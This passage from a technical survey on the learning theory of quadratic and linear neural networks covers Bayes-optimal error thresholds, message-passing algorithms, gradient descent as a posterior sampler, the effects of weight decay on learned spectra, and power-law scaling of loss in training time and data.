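All inputs and weights are independent Gaussians with unit variance, and each z_k is Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The learner knows all of this, including m and Δ, but not the weights or the noise. Its best prediction is the average output over the posterior distribution of the weights.

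As in the previous section, only the matrix S matters for prediction. Here S = (w_1w_1ᵀ + ⋯ + w_mw_mᵀ)/m, and its prior mean is the identity. A learner without data should therefore predict |x|²/d + Δ. Excluding the unavoidable noise, the average squared error of this prediction is 2/m. Let ε be the corresponding error of the best method, divided by 2/m, so that ε = 1 without data and ε = 0 for perfect prediction. The formula for ε holds as d, m and n go to infinity with κ = m/d and α = n/d² fixed.

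### From labels to a noisy copy of S

Subtracting the average label and multiplying by √d turns each example into a measurement of S:

tr(ZS) + noise of variance σ², with Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d and σ² = 2Δ(2 + Δ)/κ.

The matrices Z are hard to analyse, so Maillard and colleagues replace each one with a symmetric Gaussian matrix G whose entries have the same variances, 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. All but one of the eigenvalues of Z equal −1/√d, whereas those of G spread from −2 to 2. But Z enters the learning problem only through tr(ZS), which is the sum of the terms λ_i((q_i·x)² − 1)/√d over the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors q_i of S. When many of the λ_i have comparable size, the central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian, like tr(GS). With a single hidden unit, the sum has only one term and the replacement fails.

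With Gaussian measurements, the n examples are as informative about S as one noisy copy of the whole matrix,

Y = S + √ν G,

for a suitable noise variance ν. Estimating S from Y is called matrix denoising, and the best estimator is known. Since the prior favours no direction, the estimator keeps the eigenvectors of Y and corrects only the eigenvalues. Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, so the correction pulls them back together: λ becomes λ − 2νh(λ), where h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λ′) over the other eigenvalues λ′.

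Two equations then determine ν and ε:

ν = (σ² + 2ε/κ)/(4α),

ε = κν[1 − (4π²/3) ν ∫ρ_ν(λ)³ dλ].

In the first equation, σ² + 2ε/κ is the variance of the gap between a rescaled label and its best prediction. It combines the label noise with the remaining uncertainty about S, and more examples (a larger α) reduce its effect. The second equation gives the error of the best denoiser. The function ρ_ν is the density of the eigenvalues of Y, which for large d is a fixed curve that depends only on κ and ν. Its value at each λ can be found by solving a cubic equation.

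The same formula applies when the target network has random readout weights, which the learner must also infer. Only the eigenvalue density of S and the noise variance σ² change.

### The threshold for perfect prediction

Without label noise, the first equation becomes ε = 2ακν, and substituting it into the second gives

1 − 2α = (4π²/3) ν ∫ρ_ν(λ)³ dλ.

Perfect prediction corresponds to ν → 0. If κ < 1, a fraction 1 − κ of the eigenvalues of S are exactly zero. A little noise spreads them into a narrow semicircle, and the right-hand side tends to (1 − κ)². If κ > 1, S has no such cluster of zeros, and the right-hand side tends to 0. The error therefore reaches zero at

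α = κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and α = 1/2 if κ ≥ 1.

With d = 200 and m = 100, we have κ = 1/2, and the threshold is α = 0.375, or 15,000 examples. The network has 20,000 weights, but the rotations of its hidden layer that leave the output unchanged have 4,950 free parameters. Subtracting these leaves 15,050, which matches the threshold up to a correction that becomes negligible for large d. With 400 hidden units, the network would have 80,000 weights, but the threshold would rise only to 20,000 examples, because a symmetric 200-by-200 matrix has 20,100 free entries.

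Even a network that predicts perfectly does not recover the individual weights, because no number of examples determines the rotation. The rotation a trained network ends up with depends on its initial weights. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that a network trained on a fresh example at every step converges to the zero-error weights closest to its initial ones.

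The width determines how the error falls as n approaches the threshold. In the limit of small κ, the error stays at 1 until n is half the number of weights. From there to the threshold, it is 4r(1 − r), where r is the number of examples per weight. In the limit of large κ, it is 1 − 2α.

The second expression is also the error of a model with fixed features, at any width. Suppose a learner uses the products x_ix_j as features and fits their coefficients by linear regression, choosing the solution closest to the no-data prediction. The examples determine S along a fraction 2α of the directions in which it can vary and say nothing about the rest, so the error is 1 − 2α. Here is how this compares with the best possible method for d = 200 and m = 100, from a numerical solution of the two equations:

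| Examples | Fixed features | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 14,000 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15,000 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both the best method and the kernel method can represent a quadratic target exactly. The best method's remaining advantage is that it needs fewer examples, because it uses the fact that S has no negative eigenvalues and at most 100 positive ones.

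Label noise removes the threshold. The optimal error then decreases smoothly and approaches zero only as α goes to infinity.

### An algorithm that reaches the optimal error

Averaging over the posterior directly would mean integrating over 20,000 weights in this example. Maillard and colleagues propose a practical alternative, GAMP-RIE, which combines generalised approximate message passing with the denoiser described above (a "rotationally invariant estimator"). It starts from a random estimate of S and repeats four steps:

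1. Predict every label from the current estimate, subtracting a correction for the influence that the same label had on that estimate in the previous round.
2. Divide the gap between each label and its prediction by the variance expected for that gap.
3. Add to the estimate a sum of the matrices Z, weighted in proportion to these scaled gaps. The result behaves like S plus Gaussian noise of known variance.
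4. Denoise this matrix by correcting its eigenvalues. The denoising formula also gives the expected error of the new estimate, which sets the variances for the next round.

The first step needs the correction because each label helped produce the estimate that now predicts it. Without the correction, errors from successive rounds would build on each other, and the matrix in the third step would no longer look like S plus fresh noise.

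One round of the algorithm amounts to applying the first equation for ν and then the second for ε. When the algorithm converges, both equations hold. If they had several solutions, the algorithm could get stuck at one with a higher error than necessary, but Maillard and colleagues found a single solution in every case they examined. For a target with one hidden unit and no noise, however, approximate message passing needs about 1.13d examples to learn perfectly, although about d are enough in principle.

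In simulations with κ = 1/2 and 100 or 200 input dimensions, GAMP-RIE's average error over eight runs closely matched the formula, with and without noise. But the algorithm estimates S directly and has no hidden units, so it can reach the best possible prediction without forming a hidden representation.

Barbier and colleagues extended GAMP-RIE to other activations. For ReLU targets with binary hidden weights, GAMP-RIE matched the theoretical error of a learner that does not specialise, even at sample sizes where their Monte Carlo sampling of the posterior had higher error. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* raises the question of whether any polynomial-time algorithm can predict better when the number of examples grows as d².

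### Gradient descent as a sampler

Maillard and colleagues also trained quadratic networks by ordinary gradient descent, with the same width as the target (κ = 1/2) and initial weights drawn from the prior. With noiseless labels, the error of a single run was almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal error. They had expected gradient descent to fall short of the optimum in a more complicated way, because the problem is not convex for κ < 1. When they trained from 64 random initializations on the same data and averaged the resulting S matrices, the error came very close to the optimum.

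A random draw from the posterior would give the same factor of two. Given the data, the target's S is such a draw. If the trained network's S is another, independent draw, each lies at an average squared distance ε from the posterior mean, and their deviations from it are independent, so the average squared distance between the two matrices is 2ε. Averaging many draws approximates the posterior mean and halves the error. Maillard and colleagues therefore conjecture that gradient descent from random starts samples the posterior in this setting.

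A single run can still be a poor choice. Its error is twice the optimal error in the table, which is about 1.3 for 5,000 examples, worse than predicting without data, and about 0.5 for 10,000, the same as regression on fixed features. A single run clearly beats that regression only closer to the threshold, with an error of about 0.1 compared with 0.3 at 14,000 examples. The average over starts does better throughout, but it generally requires a larger network, with 200 hidden units, because an average of many matrices of rank 100 usually has full rank.

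It is unclear why gradient descent should sample the posterior. Maillard and colleagues argue heuristically by splitting the learned S into a combination of the training set's matrices xxᵀ and a remainder that the data do not constrain. Averaging over initializations would cancel the remainder, and they suggest that the optimal method also sets it to zero. This argument is incomplete, because removing everything outside the span of these matrices gives the fixed-feature solution, which has an error of 0.5 at 10,000 examples, compared with an optimal error of 0.25. Since S has limited rank and no negative eigenvalues, the examples also provide information about the part outside that span.

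Martin and colleagues connect the posterior of Maillard and colleagues to Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent. The long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics matches this posterior if training uses weight decay and a suitable noise level, and the trained network is as wide as the target. Plain gradient descent has no such noise, and its only randomness comes from the initial weights.

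*Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) reports the same effect in a related model, where the inputs are sequences of vectors and the labels depend on a product of two unknown matrices. Without label noise, single runs of gradient descent again had twice the optimal error, and averaging over starting points reduced the error to the optimum. In another setting, averaging did not reach the optimum.

The pattern does not hold for quadratic networks with label noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each hidden unit, the average over starts stayed close to the optimum only for small samples. From about α = 0.3 on, all starts led to the same function, so averaging changed nothing and the error remained above the optimum. With stronger noise, this happened from about α = 0.2. Even slight weight decay also made different starts converge to the same function, but the error stayed above the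 optimum.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Maillard and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method and also outlined a possible proof. They proved the part about matrix denoising, but only conjectured that Gaussian matrices can replace the matrices Z and that the n Gaussian measurements then reduce to a single denoising problem.

Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) prove the formula for the Bayes-optimal error in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*. To justify the Gaussian replacement, they gradually turn each Z into a Gaussian matrix and show that the information the labels carry about S does not change to leading order. They then gradually turn the problem with Gaussian measurements into the denoising problem. Earlier work on estimating matrices from linear measurements mostly assumed a rank much smaller than d and left constants unspecified, whereas this theorem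 gives the exact limiting error at linear width.

It also confirms what Cui and colleagues expected for a class of quadratic functions, including those with constant and linear terms. A learner can estimate these terms from any number of examples that grows faster than d, so the number needed is negligible compared with d².

The theorem excludes κ = 1 because an inequality that the proof needs is unavailable there. Xu and colleagues expect this gap to be an artefact of their method. The theorem also requires some Gaussian noise on the labels, so it does not directly cover the noiseless threshold.

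Half of the threshold result can still be proved for clean labels. A learner can add noise to clean labels, so its best error is no higher than the formula gives for any small amount of noise. Above the threshold, this bound goes to zero as the noise does. The argument does not show that the error stays positive below the threshold. For κ ≥ 1, the earlier result of Gamarnik and colleagues already guarantees perfect prediction from d(d + 1)/2 noiseless examples.

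The theorem concerns the best possible error, not the error of particular algorithms. The equations that track GAMP-RIE's progress are proved for the case where Gaussian matrices replace the matrices Z, but Maillard and colleagues only conjecture that they hold for real inputs. The evidence that gradient descent samples the posterior comes from simulations. Maillard and colleagues also expect the error formula to hold for non-Gaussian target weights, but this depends on a conjecture about matrix denoising that they describe as debated.

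## How weight decay limits the number of learned directions

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, is standard in training practical networks. In both solvable models, it keeps the weights small and also removes weak directions from the learned function. It removes them because the penalty, expressed in terms of the function, is a nuclear norm for a two-layer linear network and a trace for a quadratic one.

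### From squared weights to singular values

Take a two-layer linear network and add (λ/2)(|W_1|² + |W_2|²) to half the average squared error, where |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Many pairs of matrices have the same product M, and training with the penalty favours the cheapest pair. If the product is a single positive number u = ab, then a² + b² = 2u + (a − b)², which is smallest when a = b. For matrices, let the columns of U and V be the output and input directions of M. The sum of the singular values of M is then

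tr(UᵀW_2W_1V) ≤ |W_2||W_1| ≤ (|W_1|² + |W_2|²)/2.

Balanced weights turn both inequalities into equalities. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as the rank of M, the lowest possible penalty is therefore λ times the nuclear norm of M.

With whitened inputs, the modes separate. Giving strength u to a mode of strength s costs (s − u)²/2 + λu, which is smallest at

u = max(s − λ, 0).

For λ = 1.5, the network learns a mode of strength 3 at strength 1.5 and does not learn a mode of strength 1. A penalty of the same size on the squared entries of M would instead shrink a mode of strength s to s/(1 + λ), so the network would learn both modes, at strengths 1.2 and 0.4.

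From a balanced, aligned start, the mode equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u). This is the earlier equation with s − λ in place of s, so a mode with s < λ shrinks exponentially. The imbalance between the layers' weights, D = W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2, was conserved without weight decay but now shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt/τ). As D shrinks, the hidden layer gradually stops responding to input directions other than those of the surviving modes. If λ is small, this can take much longer than fitting the data.

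A related limit applies to more flexible hidden layers. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (Li and Huang, 2026) treats the hidden features of the training inputs as freely adjustable and penalises the squared size of both the features and the readout weights. Wherever training converges, each input's features are a weighted sum of the readout vectors. There is one readout vector per output, so the hidden representations in a network with ten outputs span at most ten dimensions.

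### The trace penalty in quadratic networks

For a quadratic network with readout weights of 1, no minimisation over pairs of matrices is necessary, because

|W|² = tr(WᵀW) = tr S.

S has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace is also its nuclear norm. Erba and colleagues use this identity to calculate what a wide quadratic network learns from a narrower one. The target network has m* = κ*d hidden units, and the trained network has m ≥ d. The training data are n = αd² Gaussian inputs whose labels contain noise of variance Δ. Both networks subtract the average from each squared unit and divide their output by the square root of their width. With this scaling, S = WᵀW/√(md), and minimising the total squared error plus λ|W|² is equivalent to minimising the same error plus λ√(md) tr S over all positive semidefinite S, which is a convex problem. Every local minimum of the original loss is global,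 so the solution also describes gradient descent whenever it converges to a minimum.

The solution resembles the one for the Bayes-optimal error. The data are again as informative as a noisy copy of the target's matrix, S* + δG, with the same kind of Gaussian matrix G. Weight decay lowers every eigenvalue of this copy by a cutoff t and replaces negative results with zero. To find δ and t, let J be the average, over all d eigenvalues of S* + δG, of the squared amount by which each exceeds t, and let K be the average of the amount itself. Eigenvalues below t count as zero. Write Q for the mean squared eigenvalue of S* and λ̃ for λ√(m/d). The theorem can then be rearranged into three equations:

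δ² = (Δ + 2E)/(4α),

λ̃/t = 4α − (1/δ) ∂J/∂δ,

E = Q − J + δ ∂J/∂δ + t ∂J/∂t.

E is the test error, defined as half the average squared distance from the noise-free target. The first equation says that label noise and the network's own remaining error both blur the copy, and that more data sharpen it. The second sets the cutoff, which is close to λ̃/(4α) when data are plentiful. The training loss, including the penalty, is

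d²[(λ̃δ/2t)² + λ̃K],

where the first term is the squared error on the training data and the second is the penalty.

Erba and colleagues tested these predictions for κ* = 0.2. Gradient descent closely matched the predicted test error with 300 input dimensions, and a convex solver did so with as few as 50. The learned singular values also followed the predicted distribution in 400 dimensions.

### Why excess width does little harm

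The width of the trained network enters these equations only through λ̃. Hidden units beyond d don't let the network represent any new functions. At fixed λ, the penalty on a given S grows in proportion to √m, but weaker weight decay offsets this. In 200 dimensions, a network with 20,000 hidden units has 4 million weights, a hundred times as many as one with 200 units. Both learn the same function if the wider network uses a tenth of the weight decay.

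The network's capacity to fit noise does not grow with width. Erba and colleagues find that it can fit random labels only if the number of examples n is below d²/4, which is 10,000 when d = 200. A narrower network can reach the same solution if it has at least as many units as the rank of the learned matrix S.

What matters instead is the width of the target. With noiseless labels and very weak weight decay, training selects the fit with the smallest trace. The table shows how many examples this fit needs to match the target exactly when d = 200. It also gives the Bayes-optimal threshold of Maillard and colleagues and the number of examples beyond which every fit is correct, so that weight decay is no longer needed:

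| Target units | Best possible method | Smallest-trace fit | Every fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,950 | 3,700 | 11,000 |
| 40 | 7,200 | 10,200 | 13,600 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 16,900 | 17,500 |
| 200 or more | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The last column is d²(1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4 for κ* ≤ 1. Linear regression on the products x_ix_j would need about 20,000 examples in every row, so weak weight decay saves the most examples when the target is narrow.

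Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed a formula for the same threshold. At linear width, it gives the numbers in the first column, which conflict with those in the last column. Erba and colleagues conclude that the formula is wrong at linear width. The comparison is not exact, because the network in the earlier work does not subtract the average, so its labels also reveal the trace of S. But the smallest-trace fit uses similar information and still needs more examples than the formula predicts.

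### The price of lowering every eigenvalue

The gap between the first two columns of the table arises because weight decay cannot remove noise without also shrinking the target's own eigenvalues. Suppose S* has only a few nonzero eigenvalues and δ = 1. Noise alone produces eigenvalues between −2 and 2. By a standard result on random matrices, a target eigenvalue s greater than δ produces an outlier above this range, at s + δ²/s, while a smaller one produces no outlier. Target eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5 therefore give outliers at 3.33 and 2.17, and an eigenvalue of 0.8 gives none. A cutoff of t = 2 removes the noise but also lowers the two outliers to 1.33 and 0.17. The noise also tilts the two learned directions, so their squared cosines with the true directions are 0.89 and 0.56.

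For a narrow target and small δ, this cutoff adds about 6δ² to the squared distance between S and S* for each target direction. Lowering the eigenvalue by 2δ contributes 4δ², and the tilt contributes the other 2δ². The test error is therefore E ≈ 6κ*δ². Without label noise, δ² = E/(2α), so each round of estimation multiplies the error by 3κ*/α, and the error shrinks to zero only if α > 3κ*. A method that removed the noise without shrinking the outliers would need only α > κ*, which is the Bayes-optimal threshold for narrow targets.

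Erba and colleagues derive the full curve in this limit. With r = n/(m*d) examples per target weight, the error is

(2r/9)(4 − √(6r − 2))² for 1/2 < r < 3.

The error stays at 1, its value without any data, up to r = 1/2, and is zero from r = 3. At r = 1, where the best method already predicts perfectly, the error is still 0.89. For very narrow targets, perfect prediction therefore requires three times the r that the best method needs. For the ten-unit target in the table, the ratio is about 1.9. With label noise and many examples, the error is about 3Δ/(2r), which is three times the Bayes-optimal error but falls at the same rate.

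### Targets with many weak directions

Targets with a fixed number of equally important units have a clear threshold. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) study targets whose directions gradually weaken, with eigenvalues √d/i^γ for i = 1, 2, …, d and γ > 1/2. They assume noisy labels and a trained network with at least d units, and analyse the minimum of the regularised loss, not how long training takes to reach it.

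The outlier rule explains how the error falls. When n is much larger than d and weight decay is well chosen, δ² is of order d²/n, so the i-th direction stands out from the noise if √d/i^γ exceeds roughly d/√n. The number of learned directions therefore grows as

(n/d)^(1/(2γ)).

The squared strength of the remaining directions, averaged over the d eigenvalues, then gives an error of order

(d/n)^(1 − 1/(2γ)).

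For γ = 1, the network learns ten times as many directions from a hundred times as much data, and its error falls by a factor of ten. This continues until n is of order d^(1+2γ), when the network has learned all d directions. After that, the remaining error comes only from noise in the learned eigenvalues and directions, and it falls as d²/n. Defilippis and colleagues find that the best choice of weight decay achieves the same rates as the Bayes-optimal method.

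With very weak weight decay, the error does not fall steadily:

| Number of examples | Error | Eigenvalues of the learned S |
|---|---|---|
| Well below d | Constant | Mostly zero, with a little noise |
| From d to d^(1 + 4γ/(14γ−5)) | Falls as (d/n)^(1 − 1/(2γ)) | Outliers from the target and a bulk of noise |
| From there to d² | Rises as (n/d²)^(2/5) | More outliers, but also more noise |
| Near d² | Peaks at order λ̃^(−2/3) | Mostly noise |
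| Well above d² | Falls as d²/n | A shrinking bulk with outliers, later a heavy tail |

For γ = 1, the error starts to rise at n of order d^(13/9). The network continues to learn new directions, but its predictions get worse because fitting noise adds more error than the new directions remove. Defilippis and colleagues divide the error into learned noise, target directions the network has missed, and inaccuracies in the directions it has learned. Increasing weight decay reduces the learned noise but can increase the other two parts. When noise matters, the best cutoff is therefore at the edge of the bulk, just high enough to remove the bulk.

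Strong weight decay keeps all eigenvalues at zero until n reaches order λ̃d^(3/2). The error then falls as (λ̃d^(3/2)/n)^(2 − 1/γ) while the network learns directions one after another. If λ̃ is much larger than d^(γ−1/2), the network learns all directions while weight decay still shrinks their eigenvalues substantially, and the error falls as (λ̃d²/n)². Once n is well above λ̃²d², weight decay no longer matters and the error again falls as d²/n.

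Defilippis and colleagues find the same exponents for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, with n in place of n/d. Weight decay in these networks is equivalent to penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients, as LASSO does. The two models differ in how the error rises before the peak.

These rates depend on the conjecture that the equations of Erba and colleagues hold beyond the case in which they are proved, where n is proportional to d² and weight decay is fixed. Simulations with 100 to 800 input dimensions agreed closely with the predictions far outside that case.

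### How depth turns gradual transitions into jumps

In a two-layer linear network, lowering the weight decay λ makes modes appear one after another, strongest first, and each grows gradually from zero. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes this as a series of continuous phase transitions and shows that they become abrupt in deeper networks.

With L balanced weight matrices, a mode of strength u requires a weight of u^(1/L) in each matrix. The cost to minimise is then

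(s − u)²/2 + (Lλ/2)u^(2/L).

For L = 2, the penalty is λu, as before. For L ≥ 3, it rises infinitely steeply at u = 0 and flattens as u grows, so strengths just above zero are never worth their cost. As λ falls, the best strength jumps from zero to s(L − 2)/(L − 1). Applied to modes of strength 3 and 1, the formula of Ladewig and colleagues for the critical λ gives these values:

| Weight matrices | Mode 3: critical λ | Mode 3: strength after transition | Mode 1: critical λ | Mode 1: strength after transition |
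|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0, then grows gradually | 1 | 0, then grows gradually |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

In deeper networks, the result of training also depends on the starting weights. For L ≥ 3, u = 0 is a local minimum at every positive λ, because near zero the penalty is quadratic in the weights while the reduction in error is cubic or higher order. A mode therefore grows only if its weights start above a barrier. If a three-matrix network starts with u = 0.001 in both modes, as in the earlier examples, each weight is 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the barrier is about 0.07 for the strong mode, which grows, and about 0.20 for the weak mode, which shrinks to zero even though learning it to strength 0.78 would give a lower regularised loss. A two-matrix network with the same λ learns the weak mode to strength 0.8 from any positive balanced start.

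Conversely, a three-matrix network that has already learned the strong mode keeps it if λ rises slowly past 1.72. It loses the mode only when λ reaches about 2.04, where the mode's strength drops from 0.75 to zero. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Noise in training can carry a network over the barrier, but this is rare.

Ladewig and colleagues relate these transitions to the saddle points a network passes when training from small weights without weight decay. In networks with at least three matrices, weak weight decay turns saddles where the network has learned only the strongest modes into local minima, so the network can stop permanently at a stage it would otherwise pass through. Their exact results require inputs that vary along the same axes as the task. In simulations where the axes differed, the transitions followed a similar pattern, but the learned directions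 rotated as λ changed.

### Comparison with practical networks

The evidence from nonlinear networks is mixed. Ladewig and colleagues trained tanh networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian data and found jumps close to those predicted for linear networks. This is a weak test, since a linear function is optimal for such data. They also trained sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST. Under strong weight decay, the effective rank, a measure of how many singular values contribute substantially, jumped at similar values of λ in every layer. Below about λ = 0.02, the linear description failed, as the layers no longer matched and their singular values no longer appeared suddenly.

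For quadratic networks, the comparison is between the shapes of weight spectra. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described several recurring shapes in trained networks, including a bulk with outliers, outliers that merge with the edge of the bulk, and heavy tails. Defilippis and colleagues obtain these shapes in their model and use the same names for some of them. Erba's talk slides, *Feature Learning in Quadratic Networks and Attention Layers*, show the model's spectra beside the empirical ones and list predictive power in real networks as a next step. The spectra therefore look similar, but the model has not yet predicted the spectrum or test error of a particular practical network.

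Martin and Mahoney also associate heavy tails with good predictions. Defilippis and colleagues see support for this in their model, where the spectrum of the best-regularised network becomes heavy-tailed as the amount of data grows. But they assume a target with a heavy-tailed spectrum, and the tail appears in the learned weights once there are enough data to reveal the weak directions. The tail also appears when weight decay is too strong and the error is well above the optimum, so a heavy tail alone does not show that a network predicts well.

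## Gradient descent in quadratic networks and scaling laws in training time

The weight-decay results describe only where training ends. For a quadratic network with unlimited data, the path training takes also has an exact formula. Starting from small weights, the network learns the directions of its target one after another, as a linear network learns its modes. If the target has many directions of gradually decreasing strength, these steps combine so that the loss falls as a smooth power law in training time.

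### An exact solution with unlimited data

Let W now have the weight vectors as its columns, so that S = WWᵀ, and let A be the target's matrix. Suppose the network subtracts the average from each squared unit. With Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the loss is then proportional to |WWᵀ − A|², and gradient flow gives, up to a rescaling of time,

dW/dt = (A − WWᵀ)W.

This equation is the Oja flow, which Erkki Oja introduced in 1982 as a model of principal component analysis, a method for finding the main directions of variation in data. Without the subtraction, the equation gains the term ½ tr(A − WWᵀ)W, which strengthens all directions together when tr(WWᵀ) is below tr(A) and weakens them when it is above. Weight decay subtracts a multiple of the identity from A.

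Martin and colleagues build on a known closed-form solution. If training starts from W_0,

S(t) = e^{tA}W_0 [I + 2W_0ᵀF(t)W_0]⁻¹ W_0ᵀe^{tA},

where F(t) is the integral of e^{2rA} from r = 0 to r = t. The matrix e^{tA} has the same eigenvectors as A, and its eigenvalues are e^{ts_i}, where the s_i are those of A.

The formula becomes simple if S starts with the same eigenvectors as A. Each eigenvalue u of S then follows

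du/dt = 2u(s − u),

which is the logistic equation for a mode of a two-layer linear network. In the linear network, u is the product of two equal weights, and here it is the square of one weight. If s is negative, u shrinks to zero, because S cannot have negative eigenvalues. If s = 0, u also shrinks, but only as 1/(2t).

### Why the largest eigenvalues survive

A network with m < d hidden units can learn at most m directions. The weights evolve as W(t) = e^{tA}W_0R(t), where R(t) is an invertible m-by-m matrix, so the hidden units span the same space as the columns of e^{tA}W_0. Multiplying by e^{tA} stretches the component along the i-th eigenvector by e^{ts_i}. The span therefore turns towards the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, unless the initial span is orthogonal to one of them, which has probability zero for random Gaussian weights. Within that span, the network learns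 the positive eigenvalues and drops the negative ones.

Suppose A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and a single hidden unit starts with a component 100 times larger along the weaker direction. The ratio of its component along the stronger direction to its component along the weaker one grows as e^{2t}. The two are equal at t = 2.3, and by t = 4.6 the component along the stronger direction is 100 times larger. The unit may fit the weaker direction for a while, but that fit is a saddle point.

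Sorting the directions takes longer if their eigenvalues are close. At linear width, the eigenvalues of A can fill a continuous range, so some gaps are tiny. For this case, Martin and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the eigenvalues' current and final contributions to S falls as a power of time:

- It falls as 1/t if the network has fewer units than A has positive eigenvalues. At time t, the network has not yet sorted eigenvalues within about 1/t of the cutoff. These make up a share of order 1/t, and each contributes a fixed amount.
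- It falls as 1/t³ if the network has more units than that. Only eigenvalues within about 1/t of zero are still inaccurate. Their share is again of order 1/t, but each has a squared error of only about 1/t².

Both laws require a positive density of eigenvalues at the cutoff. In a network of finite size, the decay eventually becomes exponential, but only at times of order d.

### Training on a finite dataset

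With a finite dataset, gradient descent uses the same examples at every step, so their accidental features influence the weights repeatedly. Martin and colleagues derive equations for this case at linear width. Unlike the Oja flow, they contain a random matrix that acts as noise and a memory term that makes each update depend on earlier values of S. Both disappear as n/d² goes to infinity.

To find where training ends, Martin and colleagues assume that the memory fades and the noise settles to a constant. With weight decay, late training then follows an Oja flow with A replaced by

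S* + δG − qI.

S* is the target's matrix, G is the random Gaussian matrix from the earlier sections, and δ and q are the noise level and cutoff from the weight decay analysis. At the end of training, the network has the m largest positive eigenvalues of this matrix. When m ≥ d, this agrees with the result Erba and colleagues obtained by studying the minimum directly.

The width m therefore matters only if more than m eigenvalues of S* + δG exceed the cutoff q. Stronger weight decay raises the cutoff and leaves fewer eigenvalues above it, whereas label noise tends to push more of them above it. A narrower network needs fewer examples because its limited rank discards weak noisy directions without shrinking the strong ones.

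The table applies their formulas to noiseless labels, 200 input dimensions and a target with 40 units. It gives the number of examples needed to learn the target exactly:

| Units in trained network | Very weak weight decay | No weight decay (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 44 | 8,200 | 7,800 |
| 60 | 9,900 | 10,200 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 13,500 |
| 200 | 10,200 | 13,600 |

At 40 units, both numbers equal the Bayes-optimal threshold. With very weak weight decay, the number of examples needed stops rising at about 87 units. Training without weight decay needs slightly fewer examples at 44 units but about a third more in wide networks.

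The simulations, mostly with 100 input dimensions, support the theory for positive weight decay. Errors, training losses and the distribution of learned eigenvalues closely matched the predictions, even for networks too narrow to reach the best positive semidefinite S. However, the derivation is not rigorous. In narrow networks, a few directions become increasingly sensitive to perturbations as d grows, according to a stability analysis, although the simulations showed no resulting disagreement with the theory. The theory also replaces the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian ones, but the two gave very similar training curves when compared at d = 150.

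Without weight decay, the fading-memory assumption fails. The final error then depends strongly on the size of the initial weights, unless there are enough examples to determine the solution.

Martin and colleagues simulated training with noisy labels and weak weight decay. The test error first fell and then rose, so stopping early would have improved predictions. The rise was larger with more examples, at least over the range they show.

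### From separate steps to a power law

Return to unlimited data, and suppose the target's strengths are s_i = i^(−β) with β > 1/2. If every direction starts at the same tiny strength u_0, the logistic solution puts the half-strength time of direction i at about

ln(s_i/u_0)/(2s_i).

For very small u_0, the logarithm is nearly the same for all the directions that matter. If T measures time in units of ln(1/u_0)/2, the network learns direction i at about T = i^β. By time T it has learned about T^(1/β) directions, and the remaining loss is proportional to the sum of the squared strengths of the others:

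Σ i^(−2β) over i > T^(1/β) ≈ T^(−(2 − 1/β))/(2β − 1).

For β = 1, the loss falls as 1/T. About 5.8% of the initial loss remains at T = 10 and 0.6% at T = 100. The network still learns each direction in a separate step, but the later steps are too small to stand out. The tenth removes only 0.6% of the initial loss.

A network with m units stops after learning m directions, which leaves a loss proportional to m^(−(2β−1)). With 50 units and β = 1, about 1.2% of the initial loss remains however long training lasts.

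If β is below 1/2, the sum of the squared strengths grows without limit as directions are added, so most of the loss comes from the many weak directions. The network has to learn a fixed fraction of the directions to reduce the loss substantially. For β = 1/4, learning a quarter of them removes about half the loss. If all strengths are equal (β = 0), the network learns all directions at about the same time, and the loss falls in a single drop.

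### Exact exponents in time, width and data

Ben Arous and colleagues prove this law for random starts, which do not share the target's eigenvectors. Their target has r perpendicular directions, where r grows more slowly than d. For β > 1/2 and a trained network of fixed width m, the loss at time t·log d approaches a limit of order

t^(−(2 − 1/β)) + m^(−(2β − 1)).

The factor log d appears because random weights initially give each direction a strength of order 1/d, and the waiting time depends on the logarithm of that strength. In the limit, for each i ≤ m, the alignment of the i-th direction with the span of the hidden units jumps from 0 to 1 at a time proportional to 1/s_i.

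Training from a random start is difficult to analyze because the directions interact, and alignment with a weaker direction can even fall for a while. Under the matrix equation, if one starting matrix is at least as large as another in every direction, it stays so throughout training. Ben Arous and colleagues use this property to enclose the random start between two starts whose directions evolve independently, then show that both give the same result as d grows.

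They extend the result to online training, in which each step uses one fresh example. With step size η, n examples correspond to a gradient-flow time of ηn, so the loss falls with the same exponent in the number of examples as in time. Up to logarithmic factors, the step size must be about 1/d, so for β > 1/2 a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the leading directions, whereas models with fixed features need about d². For β < 1/2, their guarantee requires about d·r^(1+β) examples. They conjecture that the true requirement is d·r, which their guarantee matches only for β = 0.

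For β = 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the online loss by a factor of a hundred. Defilippis and colleagues found only a factor of ten for the same decay in strengths. The results do not conflict, because they cover different limits. Defilippis and colleagues assume noisy labels and let n range over different powers of d. The online theorem assumes noiseless labels, a fixed number of learned directions as d grows, and a step size small enough to make the sampling noise negligible.

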